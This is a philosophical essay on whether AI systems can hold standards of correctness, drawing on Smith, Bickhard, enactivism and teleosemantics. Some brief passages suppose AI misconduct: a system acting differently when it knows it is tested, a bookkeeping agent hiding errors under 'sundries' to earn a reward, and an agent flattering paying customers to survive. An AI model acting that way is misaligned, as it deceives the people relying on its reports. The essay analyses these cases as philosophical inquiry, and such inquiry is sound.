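The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith also held that nothing matters to computers, but he linked this more closely to how a system represents things. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning from judgment. A system reckons when it manipulates representations that we can interpret as being about the world, but that it doesn't itself understand and can't hold to account. To judge, a system must treat objects as objects, tell appearance from reality, and be committed to getting the world right.

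Smith uses "registration" for finding the world intelligible in terms of objects, properties and relations. Early AI researchers gave their programs a world already divided into such objects, which Smith thought left out the hardest part. In *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), Lucy Keer describes his example of a group of islands. The number of islands depends on how much detail one includes, and for many outcrops of rock there is no definite answer to whether they count. Someone has to register the rocks as islands, for instance to draw a chart, and can do so well or badly.

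A registration always leaves things out, which is one reason judgment must defer to the world. If the chart shows open water and a sailor sees a rock ahead, the chart has to change. A system that treated its chart as final could still compute excellent routes, but the idea that the chart is wrong would play no part in how it worked.

Smith's best illustration is a computer with a USB stick in it. A user tells it to copy a file to the stick. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A person could be fooled too, but Smith's complaint is that the computer can't distinguish the particular stick from whatever is in the slot, so for it there is no difference between the two situations. At the moment of copying, the computer may receive nothing that reveals the swap. Smith argues that this is exactly why we need representations,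 which let us deal with things we are not in contact with.

An engineer could have the computer record the stick's serial number, which would catch this trickster but not one who had also copied the number. A better test is what the system does if it learns of the swap later. If it concludes that the file is on someone else's stick, withdraws its report that the copy succeeded, and asks for the original stick, it has kept track of a particular object and corrected its representation. The kitchen robot did much the same when it concluded that the mug had never been in the cupboard. A program could do all of this, so at least part of what Smith calls deference doesn't require that anything matter to the system.

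Smith would not have accepted that as judgment. He wrote that there must be right and wrong for the system and that the difference "must matter, to it". He also required the system to take itself to be a knower. He denied that deep learning, or any successor he had seen proposed, would lead to judgment, because nobody had begun to work on how to build or develop it. But he did not claim that machines could never have judgment, and he expected people to live alongside intelligent artificial creatures one day.

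In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a talk in Smith's memory, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says she thinks Smith's verdict is still true. She points out that the text people give language models describes a world people have already registered. This is a real difference from the sailor, but a smaller one than it seems, because the bookkeeper also learned the words "sale" and "transaction" from others. She can check them against the cash in the drawer, and a model can do the same if it can count the cash through a camera, but not if it can only consult more text. Mitchell also says that, in her view, chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake, but she doesn't argue for this at length.

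Smith's position is harder to assess because he builds so much into judgment, including prudence, wisdom and even virtue as well as deference and caring. Keer finds it difficult to tell where Smith is describing a specific mechanism and where he is leaving room for a future theory. Smith admitted that people regularly fall short of his ideal, yet their sums and reports are still correct or incorrect. So having a standard of correctness can't require judgment in his full sense, though being fit to apply one when a lot depends on the answer may require it.

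### Can an optimiser be committed to anything?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues for a stronger conclusion than Smith's, that a system working entirely by optimisation can never respond to norms, however capable it becomes. Sarma sets consciousness aside and considers only how a system controls what it does.

Any physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing power. Sarma infers that it needs mechanisms for choosing which inputs to process, deciding when to stop, and preserving rules of thumb. The bookkeeper looks at the cash sales first, stops when she has enough evidence, and relies on the rule about nines unless she finds that it doesn't apply. A language model has all three kinds of mechanism, but Sarma holds that they respond to statistics and numerical thresholds, whereas the bookkeeper's respond to relevance and evidence.

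These mechanisms can fail, so the system also needs an alarm that directly interrupts its work. The alarm must go off because the system is about to cross a boundary, not because stopping would score better than continuing. Sarma compares a pilot with an autopilot in a storm where the instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps computing the best course from bad readings, while the pilot stops relying on them because it would be wrong to continue. A system that can respond to norms must therefore have some boundaries that it won't trade for anything ("incommensurability") and be able to suspend its work when it is about to cross one ("apophatic responsiveness").

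Sarma adds that the alarm must work without reasoning, like the pain that makes someone pull a hand from a hot stove, or like a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its main program hangs. A system that had to infer that its processing was faulty would be relying on that same processing, so it would need a second monitor to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

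Language models supposedly can't have such an alarm because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings and give each answer a single score that combines accuracy, politeness and brevity. They then adjust the language model to favor answers with high scores. Sarma argues that if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for anything worth 101.

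The argument depends on the premise that maximising an objective determines everything the system does, down to each change in its internal state. This is doubtful even of a plain language model, because it runs together two processes:

*training:* change the weights θ so as to raise the expected score R(x, y)

*use:* draw an answer y with probability p(y|x; θ)

The score R appears only in the first line. After training, an ordinary model doesn't compute how many points an answer would earn or compare this with the points for stopping. Its weights come from an optimisation that may not have reached a maximum, and they could in principle have come to implement many different procedures.

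Sarma makes a similar point about people. Evolution optimised our ancestors for reproductive fitness, but it produced creatures that carry out particular adaptations and don't calculate their fitness at every step. Sarma concludes that humans escape the argument. A trained network seems able to escape it in the same way. The network still picks its words by their probability, but this doesn't show that it trades accuracy for points. Sarma also concedes that one can redescribe almost any behaviour, including self-sacrifice, as optimisation, and that such descriptions don't settle what governs the behaviour.

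Nor does optimisation always make values tradeable. Suppose a program ranks ledgers by accuracy and uses speed only to break ties:

(a, s) is better than (a′, s′) if a > a′, or if a = a′ and s > s′

If a program ranks accuracy strictly above speed, no gain in speed makes up for any loss in accuracy. When both can vary continuously, no single numerical score can represent this ranking, but the program can still look for the best option. Sarma replies that a system which ranks its aims this way must at some point decide that it has done enough for the first aim, and that this point reveals a rate of exchange between the aims. That is true of a program that treats 99 per cent accuracy as good enough, but not of one that follows the strict ranking.

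Developers can't train a network on the strict rule directly, because the usual method needs a single score. They could instead build the rule into how a larger system chooses between the network's proposals. Sarma regards such additions as external management, like a safety filter, but leaves open whether a system with both kinds of component could have a genuine alarm. The impossibility claim therefore covers only systems that have no such component and maximise at every step.

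The alarm itself is also a problem. A watchdog timer can work without reasoning because it only has to detect that a signal has stopped. But Sarma insists that norms such as the one against asserting something without enough evidence apply in endless new contexts, which no list of rules could cover. To recognise a breach of that norm, a system would usually have to assess the evidence, which is the kind of reasoning the alarm is supposed to avoid. The bookkeeper may feel that something is wrong before she knows what it is, but that feeling comes from years of experience and is sometimes mistaken.

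### Acting from a norm

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion from Sarma. They ask whether an AI system that feels nothing could be a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense. For Rawls, persons have the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. A sense of justice requires acting *from* principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them.

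Howells-Whitaker and Lazar approach the distinction between acting from principles and merely complying with them by looking at why Rawls needed it. He was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them, and who would defect as soon as they had the power to. Their compliance falls short because it is fragile. On this view, a citizen acts from the principles if she would keep to them across the whole range of circumstances she might face, including those in which she would gain by breaking them. Commitment in this sense is a stable disposition, which a system without feelings could have.

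Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that training, a written constitution, or an internal monitor that blocks improper actions could give a system such a disposition. Researchers could also test for this disposition more thoroughly in a system than in a person. They could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another to see whether it applies the same principles, and intervene on its internal states to find out whether those principles affect its decision. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

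They don't think today's systems are persons, and they doubt that a language model on its own ever will be. But they say the possibility is "already partially realized", because current models can apply moral ideas to new cases and govern their behaviour by long documents that do much more than list forbidden acts.

Robustness alone isn't enough, though. A cash register adds correctly whether or not its owner would profit from a wrong total, but it isn't acting from the norms of arithmetic. A monitor that blocks every bad entry would make a bookkeeping program reliable without giving the rest of the program any grasp of what was wrong with the entries. The tests on internal states are therefore more important than the paper's emphasis on robustness suggests, because they could show whether the norm itself helps to explain what the system does.

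It also matters what the disposition is robust against. Sarma wants boundaries that nothing can move, but a kitchen robot with such boundaries could never have discovered the hatch. The bookkeeper should keep looking for the £90 when the owner offers her a bonus to finish early, but she should change her mind about the drawer when someone shows her the hole in it.

Researchers could reward a bookkeeping agent for closing the books by five o'clock and see whether it starts to write "sundries". They could then give it good evidence of a hole and see whether it stops searching the entries. An agent that stops searching because of the evidence, but does not write "sundries" for the reward, is committed to its standard in the way Haugeland's argument about testing requires. If it does both, Sarma's worry about tradeable values is justified for that agent, though the result would not show that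 it holds for optimisation in general.

### What a stake would add

Suppose two bookkeepers have exactly the same dispositions, but one takes pride in her work and the other is bored by it and feels no loss when she gets it wrong. The bored bookkeeper's habits are so firm that she searches for errors just as long as the other and gives up only on the same evidence. The £540 entry is wrong in both ledgers, and both bookkeepers find it and correct it because it is wrong. Something has to keep the bored bookkeeper searching, but habit can do that as well as pride can. So neither the error nor its detection depends on the bookkeeper having a stake in getting it right.

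Having a stake can even interfere with applying a standard correctly. If the owner dismisses anyone whose drawer comes up short, the bookkeeper has a strong reason to hide a shortfall under "sundries". A scientist whose reputation depends on a theory may defend it for too long. Haugeland requires the scientist to have a stake in getting things right, which is more specific than having something to lose. Pedersen reports that Rouse finds this kind of stake in Haugeland's remark that love is the mark of the human. An animal may want things only for what they offer it, whereas someone who loves something lets it change her sense of what is possible.

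But a stake might help explain whose standard it is. The bored bookkeeper could be applying the owner's standard on his behalf, just as a translator can render a speech correctly without believing it. If the owner told her to hide shortages from now on, she might do so just as diligently, and by her own standard nothing would have gone wrong. Her proud colleague would object, or comply and think less of herself. For the same reason, even if a bookkeeping agent passed both proposed tests, it could remain unclear whether the standard was its own or its developer's.

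This doesn't yet show that ownership requires feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could have a good of its own without feeling anything. They describe an artist devoted to her work but indifferent to her own happiness, and it would be odd to say that she has no conception of her good. A critic may object that nothing could be good for a being that feels nothing about anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that something can also be good for someone because it fits her existing aims, and that it is overbearing to use a contested theory of an agent's inner life to tell it that it is mistaken about its own good.

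That reply is more persuasive in politics than it is here. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens with very different theories of the mind could accept, so he had reason to leave such theories out of it. Whether a standard belongs to a system is a different question, and leaving out theories of the mind doesn't answer it. A program that stores the sentence "accurate books matter to me" and revises it now and then could satisfy Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's first description of having a conception of the good. To give the program a stake, the sentence would also have to influence what the program takes on, what it refuses, and what it gives up when its aims conflict, over a long enough period for a failure to make a difference to it later. They themselves doubt that a copy of a model which runs for a few minutes could be a person, because Rawls's capacities are exercised over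 a whole life.

Even then, one could ask why the program's failure would be bad for the program and not only for the shop. Haugeland and Smith both start from people, who already have something to lose, and neither explains how anything comes to be in that position.

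## Norms that come from keeping oneself in existence

People have careers and reputations to lose only because they are alive, and staying alive takes work. In *The interactivist model*, Mark Bickhard (2009) argues that a simple kind of norm applies to anything that has to keep itself going, and that truth and falsity develop out of this norm.

### Flames and bacteria

A candle flame goes out if it is sealed in a box, whereas an atom stays as it is. The flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, meaning that it differs from its surroundings in ways that would even out if nothing renewed them. Something outside a system can do all the renewing, as pumps do for a chemical reaction in a vat, but the flame does part of it itself. Its heat melts the wax, vaporises it in the wick, keeps the vapour hot enough to burn, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. Bickhard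 calls a system that helps to maintain itself in this way self-maintenant.

A candle flame can only burn, so it has no other way to keep going when the wax runs out. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium, an example he takes from Donald Campbell. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises and tumbles when the concentration falls. Bickhard calls it "recursively self-maintenant" because it maintains its own ability to maintain itself, by switching between activities to suit changing conditions.

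A process serves a function, in his sense, if it helps such a system persist. The heart also *has* the function of pumping, because the rest of the body can work only if something in that place pumps. A heart too weak to pump is therefore defective, regardless of what anyone wants from it.

The main rival account derives functions from history. On that view, kidneys are for filtering blood because evolution selected earlier kidneys for doing so. Bickhard objects with a thought experiment about a lion that springs into existence, molecule for molecule identical to a lion in the zoo. Because the new lion has no ancestors, its heart would have no function on the historical account, although it pumps just as well as the other lion's. Defenders of the account can accept this, because they never claimed that a function has effects of its own. But Bickhard has a point if we are looking for a norm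 the animal itself could respond to, since neither lion has access to its ancestry.

The chess program with its score reversed played badly only relative to someone's purposes. A bacterium with its responses reversed, which swam on in falling sugar and tumbled in rising sugar, would probably starve, so we can say that it swims badly without asking what anyone built it for. Bickhard claims only that some of the bacterium's activities are useful for its continued existence, not that its existence is good.

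### Anticipations that can fail

Swimming up a gradient helps the bacterium only if there is food at the top. In Bickhard's terms, the swimming presupposes that the surroundings are of the right kind, and this presupposition can be false. He takes this to be the most basic form of representation. But if a substance fits the bacterium's sugar receptor and is indigestible, the bacterium will swim towards it and starve, and may never register that anything was wrong.

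To register an error, a system has to anticipate how its interaction with the world will go. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, describes how it could do this without already having representations, which would make the explanation circular. Suppose a frog sees a fly and also the shadow of a hawk:

1. The frog has one routine for flicking out its tongue and another for jumping into the water. Something in the frog marks both as available now, much as a computer program can hold a pointer to a subroutine.
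2. Each routine is linked to an internal state in which it should end, such as the state that swallowing produces.
3. The frog selects a routine on the basis of these states.
4. The routine runs, and the frog either enters the expected state or doesn't.
5. Either result is a fact inside the frog, so it can affect what the frog does next.

The frog doesn't need a picture of a fly for any of this. If the dark spot is only a mark on a leaf, the tongue comes back empty and the anticipation is false. The frog can register that the expected state hasn't occurred without knowing what was on the leaf. If it swallows a small lead pellet, though, the expected state may well occur, and the frog will register the mistake only if it also anticipates something further, such as being less hungry afterwards.

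### Why learning needs detectable error

Bickhard complains that other theories of representation explain at most how a representation can be false, not how the animal could find out that it is. Suppose a detector for cows in an animal's brain responds to a horse on a dark night. Jerry Fodor proposed that this response is an error because horses set off the detector only because cows do, while cows would set it off even if horses never did. Someone who can see that it is a horse could apply this test, but the animal can't, because it would first have to find out without relying on the detector that the thing in front of it is a horse.

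The difficulty is an old sceptical one. To check a representation against the world, it seems that we would have to step outside ourselves and compare the two, and nobody can do that. Bickhard thinks that philosophers have been too quick to shelve this problem, and his reason concerns learning:

1. A system learns from an error only if it changes because something went wrong.
2. An error that only an observer could detect makes no difference inside the system.
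3. So a system that could never detect its own errors could not learn from them.
4. Animals do learn from their errors.
5. So any theory on which they cannot detect them is false.

The theory must explain what he calls system-detectable error, an error that the system itself can register and use to guide what it does next. Anticipation makes such errors possible because the frog can compare the state it expected with the state it reached. Both states are inside the frog, so it doesn't need the sceptic's outside view to compare them.

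Step 3 allows for a system that improves because someone else detects its errors. An engineer could adjust a robot after every mistake, and the robot would get better without detecting any of the mistakes itself. Bickhard would say that the engineer has redesigned the robot, and that the robot hasn't learned. That is partly a choice about how to use the word "learn", but the distinction is real, since the robot will stop improving when the engineer stops adjusting it.

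A failed anticipation also shows only that at least one presupposition was false. The frog can't tell from an empty tongue whether the fly moved or was never there. Haugeland's hiker could work out which of her reports to give up because she had standards that connected them. Bickhard's simplest learners can only try something else and keep what works, so he concludes that learning must fundamentally proceed by variation and selection.

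### Three conditions for agency

Enactivism, a related approach in cognitive science, also explains minds by the way living things keep themselves going. Its central notion is autonomy, the property of a system whose own processes produce and maintain it as a distinct unit. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used this notion to set out three conditions for being an agent:

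- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A bacterium's metabolism makes the membrane that encloses it and the components that carry on the metabolism.
- **Normativity:** this activity determines what is good or bad for the system. Sugar is good for the bacterium, and a chemical that dissolves its membrane is bad.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with the environment, and regulates them by its own norms. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but doesn't perform it.

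Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply these conditions to language models. They argue that a network of habits can sustain itself, as a metabolism does, because exercising a habit strengthens it. A person's norms as a philosopher, for example, come from an identity that consists of such habits. On their view, agency doesn't require a metabolism, so being made of silicon doesn't by itself rule a system out.

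They find that language models fail the condition of individuality, because people build and maintain both the models and the machines that run them. It is even hard to say what the individual would be, since the trained network is a fixed set of operations, the text passing through it keeps changing, and the hardware would run any other program just as well. A model stored on a disk resembles Bickhard's example of the atom, because it stays as it is when left alone. A running model needs a constant supply of power, but its output usually doesn't help keep the power on, so it resembles his example of the reaction in the vat.

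Barandiaran and Almendros reach the same negative verdict on normativity, for two reasons. The model doesn't risk disintegrating if it performs badly, and the measure of error that developers use to train it plays no part in its own operations. They also observe that models can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but never "realize" their mistake unprompted. This observation is much weaker than the other two points because, like Janović and Babič's similar claim, it doesn't fit models trained to reason at length. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves note that developers now build self-evaluation into such models. But even a model that caught all its mistakes would fail their condition, because what makes them mistakes would have nothing to do with its continued existence.

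They think a language model partly meets the requirement of interactional asymmetry. It responds to a prompt and keeps no internal state between responses, so they compare it to something rolling downhill. But each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input, which changes the slope as it rolls.

### What an agent loop adds

Developers increase this effect by running a model in an agent loop, software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds back the results of its actions. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss loops that add stored memories, plans, evaluations of earlier output, tools such as web browsers, and exchanges with other models. They liken the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They concede that a carefully built loop lets a model partly escape its reactive nature, and that more of the interaction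 then originates with the model. They still deny that the result is a genuine agent, because the loop supplies neither individuality nor norms.

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, repeat the verdict for newer tools, including ones that manage a user's calendar. They rely on the earlier analysis, so their agreement is not independent support. They add an example of how having one's own norms changes a conversation. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired, worry about you or try to change how you see it, whereas a chatbot can keep the same tone for as long as you like. They acknowledge that chatbots sometimes contradict their users but regard this as a different kind of friction.

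Suppose an agent built on a language model has to pay for its own computing from a bank account, and its provider deletes it when the money runs out. Its work would then help to keep it in existence, as a flame's heat helps to keep the flame burning. Enactivists could reply that the agent makes none of its own parts, and that it would be deleted for not paying only because the provider decided so. The provider's decision isn't conclusive by itself, because a bacterium didn't choose to need sugar either. But the bacterium needs sugar because of how it produces itself, while the provider could cancel the agent's need for money at any time without changing the agent. A program that also repaired its own files and moved itself to new machines would be harder to dismiss.

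### Robots that keep a variable within bounds

Some researchers have tried to build self-maintaining organisation on a small scale. They often start from the work of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who held that an animal survives only if its essential variables, such as its temperature, stay within limits. When one of them leaves its limits, the animal changes its behaviour until the variable returns.

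Ezequiel Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), applied this idea to a simulated robot that seeks light. He gave each of the robot's artificial neurons a range of activity. A neuron's connections could change only when its activity left this range. Di Paolo then used artificial evolution, which varies the better performers over many generations, to produce robots that approached one light after another while their neurons stayed in range.

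Next Di Paolo swapped left and right in the robots' vision. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), which builds on his model, describes this as a minimal version of an experiment on a human being that Taylor published in 1962. At first the robots could no longer find the light. In most cases their neurons then left the permitted range, which set off changes in the connections. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also adapted eventually when he drastically altered the strength of their sensors and motors. He called the results promising but preliminary.

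The robot can detect only that its neurons are out of range, not that it is heading away from the light. Evolution has made out-of-range neurons a rough sign that the robot is failing, but the inversion pushed them out of range in most cases, not all. If the neurons stay in range, nothing prompts the robot to change, and it could go on missing the light.

Di Paolo also chose the standard, by setting the neurons' range and selecting robots that approach lights. He could equally have selected robots that settle down only in the dark. A robot whose neurons leave their range continues to exist, whereas an animal that gets too cold dies whatever anyone has decided. So the robot's way of responding to trouble is its own, but the norm that determines what counts as trouble is still derived.

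Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov (2006), in *Interactivism in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Intelligent Robotics*, aimed to follow Bickhard more directly. Their simulated agent Petitagé moves through mazes using an inborn schema, a fixed sequence of steps forward, backward, left and right. It tries each step in order and skips any that a wall blocks, so the steps it completes depend on the maze. In one experiment, they switched off its navigation system and gave it the same 37-step schema in two mazes. In a maze of corridors, it completed an average of 19.6 steps, mostly in long runs forward. In a more open maze, it completed an average of 26.9 steps, with many more turns.

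Stojanov and colleagues measured how much the sequences had in common and plotted similar ones close together. Those from the same maze tended to cluster, though the plot fitted the data poorly. Its "stress", a measure of misfit that is zero for a perfect plot, was 0.38, and statisticians usually call anything above 0.2 poor. They offered this calculation as one way to build the pattern detector the agent would need, so in the experiment the researchers, not Petitagé, told the mazes apart. The environment clearly affected what the agent did, but the experiment didn't test whether Petitagé could notice a mistake.

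Petitagé's full design also includes an innate value system, which ranks outcomes and might, for example, send the agent to a place with "food". The original rightly puts "food" in quotation marks, because Petitagé doesn't need food to keep running. Its designers decide what it values, as Di Paolo did for his robot.

Tam-Tam, a much smaller program that Buisson wrote in about 400 lines of code, comes closer to Bickhard's idea of detectable error. A user taps a rhythm on one key, and the program predicts when the next tap will come. It runs several rhythmic patterns side by side, stretches or compresses them, and makes altered copies when none of them fits. It uses the pattern that best predicts the taps to make its next prediction. A late tap falsifies the program's own prediction, and the program changes as a result, but it would run just as long if it got every tap wrong.

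A system can therefore detect errors without keeping itself in existence. Bickhard's five steps would work in a machine, and he describes them partly in a programmer's terms. If self-maintenance adds anything, it explains whose standard the errors violate.

### Whether a lone organism has norms

Some critics deny that self-maintenance gives even a bacterium norms of its own. In *Enactivism, Action and Normativity* (2015), Manuel Heras-Escribano, Jason Noble and Manuel de Pinedo argue from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules that norms are essentially social. They think enactivists are committed to norms that are both private and mere matters of fact, and that no such norms can exist.

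The charge of privacy recalls Wittgenstein's diarist, who had no independent fact to be wrong about. Enactivists can answer it fairly easily, because what the bacterium can digest doesn't depend on how it responds. If it swims towards the indigestible substance, it is treating something as food that isn't, and this would be true even if it were the only organism on Earth.

The other charge is harder to answer. The bacterium will starve if it swims the wrong way, and a stone will break if it falls far enough. Both are facts, so why should only the first give rise to a norm? The question draws on David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". In Bickhard's reconstruction of the argument for this principle, if the premises contain only factual terms, any new term in the conclusion must be introduced by definition. We can then replace it with the factual terms that define it, so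 the conclusion is factual too. Bickhard replies that some definitions don't allow this replacement. The axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" together, through their relations, and provide no phrase that could replace either word.

If he is right, one argument against deriving norms from facts fails, but he still hasn't derived any norms. The axioms of geometry don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do, and a critic may doubt that a description of metabolism does so just because some of its terms are defined in the same way.

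A better enactive reply is that the organism, unlike a falling stone, is guided by what is good or bad for it at the time. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone distinguishes only life from death, and that an organism must also be able to tell whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive. The bacterium tumbles when the sugar declines, long before it starves. Its own condition affects what it does now, even if no neighbour corrects it and no biologist describes it.

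Wittgensteinians can answer that a thermostat also acts before the pipes freeze. But the thermostat protects the house, while the bacterium's activity protects the processes that carry it out. This seems enough to give the enactivists a good case that the bacterium is subject to a norm of its own, in the way that a heart can pump badly. It doesn't show that the bacterium *follows* a norm, if following requires it to take one response to be right and another to be wrong, so the Wittgensteinians still have a good case on that point.

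### Useful errors

Even if the bacterium has a norm of its own, it is a norm of staying alive, which is different from getting things right. Suppose that one shadow in a hundred belongs to a hawk, that the frog loses the fly it was about to eat whenever it jumps, and that being eaten would be as bad for it as losing 1,000 flies. Over a hundred shadows, a frog that always jumps loses 100 flies, while one that never jumps loses the equivalent of 1,000 on average. Always jumping is therefore much the better policy, even though there is no hawk in 99 cases out of 100.

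The frog won't discover these errors either. It anticipates that it will land in the water unharmed, and it does. If it counted the false alarms and jumped less often as a result, it would be worse off.

The frog's survival alone doesn't settle whether it was ever wrong, just as Anna's past answers didn't settle whether she meant plus or quus. The frog made 99 errors if it took each shadow for a hawk, but none if its jumps presupposed only that a hawk was likely enough to be worth avoiding. It does exactly the same, and survives equally well, on either description.

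The agent with the bank account raises a similar problem. If its customers pay more for flattering answers than for true ones, it will last longer by flattering them. Flattery would then satisfy the norm of its own survival, but that wouldn't make its answers correct.

Bickhard's account of anticipation provides a partial reply, because anticipations can fail even when survival isn't at stake. In his example, a child who sees a toy block anticipates many things she could do with it, such as turning it over to look at the back. If the block turns out to be a hollow shell, she has made a mistake, though she is in no danger. He extends this to numbers. If a system has a routine that tries something three times and then gives up, a second system that monitors the first could represent this feature, and so represent the number three. On this version of the theory, self-maintenance explains why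 a system with anticipations exists at all, but how the interaction goes determines whether each anticipation is true or false. However, the frog's jump went exactly as anticipated, so this standard too can miss an error about what is there.

Enactivists can also appeal to the norms of habit that Barandiaran and Almendros describe. Someone whose identity is that of a mathematician has to get her sums right to keep that identity, even if her life doesn't depend on them. But a habit can sustain itself whether or not it is good. If Anna never carries when she adds, each sum strengthens the habit, and learning to carry would disrupt it. The habit may last her whole life if she never has to build anything with the totals.

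## Norms that come from training

A teacher could break Anna's habit by marking her sums. After enough crosses she would start to carry, and she would keep doing so because it had earned her ticks. Language models acquire most of their abilities in a loosely similar way, since training strengthens whatever improves their score. Some philosophers think such a history can give a system standards of correctness, even if no user supplies them.

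### What a state was selected for

Teleosemantic theories extend to representations the historical account of functions that Bickhard rejected. On that account, a heart is for pumping because pumping by earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) compares the question of why a cat has whiskers with the question of why it represents birds. Teleosemanticists give both the same kind of answer. Roughly, a state represents a condition C if states of that kind persist because earlier ones guided behaviour successfully when C held. The state is in error if it occurs when C does not hold.

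Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of brain cells that respond to edges. In one illusion, people see a triangle where the page is blank, and these cells respond although there is no edge. The cells exist because responding to real edges helped earlier animals, so this response is a mistake, even if everybody's cells do the same. The account therefore allows for regular errors, as the first of the three demands requires.

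It also helps explain what a state is about. Jerry Fodor argued, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes, that causation alone can't explain why activity in the brain represents a dog and not the light that the dog reflects. The kitchen robot's camera had the same problem. A teleosemanticist can answer that the activity represents the dog because animals benefited from dealing successfully with dogs.

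Fodor thought that appealing to functions leaves a similar problem. Suppose that the flies in a toad's pond are the only small, dark, moving things there. We can then say equally well that evolution favoured snapping at flies or that it favoured snapping at small, dark, moving things. If the toad snaps at a pellet thrown into the pond, it makes a mistake on the first description but not on the second. This is the problem of plus and quus, with the toad's ancestry in place of Anna's past sums. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided once we treat a theory of content as a scientific theory that explains behaviour. That may be right in biology, since biologists can say that toads lived on the flies and not on their darkness. The problem is more serious for trained systems, because two descriptions that fit the training equally well can correspond to very different behaviour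 afterwards.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

Training on text works by small corrections. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a passage, and the training program computes a loss from the probability of the actual continuation:

loss = −ln p(actual continuation | preceding text)

Suppose the model gives "125" a probability of 0.30 after "68 + 57 =", and the text does continue with "125". The loss is 1.20. The program works out how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. If the probability rises to 0.31, the loss falls to 1.17. The program repeats this for an enormous number of passages.

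*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection and argues that an arrangement of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss. It concedes that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in the direction of lower loss. One could add that training usually alters a single network repeatedly, so there is no population in which some variants leave more descendants than others.

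These differences matter only if functions depend on them. The historical account is meant to explain why a feature is there by citing what it does, and training permits such explanations. Suppose part of a network comes to handle carrying in addition, and training strengthened that part because it helped the network predict sums. When the part fails and the model prints "115", the part fails to do what explains its presence, just as a weak heart does. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that leading theories of content allow an individual's learning to establish functions. The theories need to allow this because people have learned abilities, such as recognising traffic lights, that evolution did not select for.

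A more troubling difference is that engineers choose what training rewards, while nobody chose what evolution rewards. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether this makes our own aims any less derived than a machine's. He imagined someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after it. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers that its builder can't foresee, so it needs to form its own plans and aims. If these aims are only derived because the robot exists for the sake of the sleeper, then ours are derived too, because natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines for preserving our genes. Our norms are also inherited, from a process that has no purposes or understanding.

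Dennett gives a good reply to the view that an inherited norm can never be one's own, but it doesn't follow that every inherited norm is one's own. A thermometer's maker also designed it for a purpose, and nobody would say that the thermometer cares about, or even applies, the standard by which its reading is wrong.

### The man from the swamp

In 1987 Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, described a better-known human counterpart to Bickhard's lion. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. But like the lion, Swampman has no history, so on a strictly historical account none of his states represents anything, and if he adds 68 and 57 and says "115", he hasn't made a mistake by any standard of his own.

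Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman's states would lack content, since he would be just as good as Davidson at crossing a road. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea, whose theory treats learning as well as evolution as a source of content, grants that a new Swampman would have no settled content at first. Presumably Swampman would acquire some as his successes and failures began to shape him.

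A copy of a trained language model differs from Swampman because its weights result from the original's training. Swampman's counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights, and defenders of the historical account can readily say that such a file means nothing.

Identical networks with different histories are a harder case for the historical account. Suppose one network learned to predict the text of old exercise books, another learned to give answers that passed a check, and both ended up with exactly the same weights. When both print "115", the first may have correctly predicted a pupil's mistake while the second has got the sum wrong. The historical account allows for this difference, but nothing in either network reflects it, much as neither of Bickhard's lions could consult its ancestry. So a history of training might determine what a system's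 standard is, but the system would still need something at work in it now to respond when it falls short.

### What training rewards

Developers train models on several objectives, which set different standards. Suppose a model learns from the writing of the town where nobody carries when adding. Visitors who do carry wrote a few of the pages, so "115" follows "68 + 57 =" 90% of the time and "125" follows it 10% of the time.

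If the objective is to predict text, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives "115" a probability of 0.9 and "125" a probability of 0.1. A model that had learned to add and gave "125" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of about 4.15, so it would be badly wrong by this standard. A model would also not be wrong to give different totals on different pages, if the pages themselves differ in this way.

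Under reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard is instead what raters are likely to prefer. If the raters are townspeople, the model should print "115" every time, and by this standard even an occasional "125" is an error. Raters who know how to carry would make "125" the correct output, but they too may prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, or approve a long proof because they can't find the gap in it.

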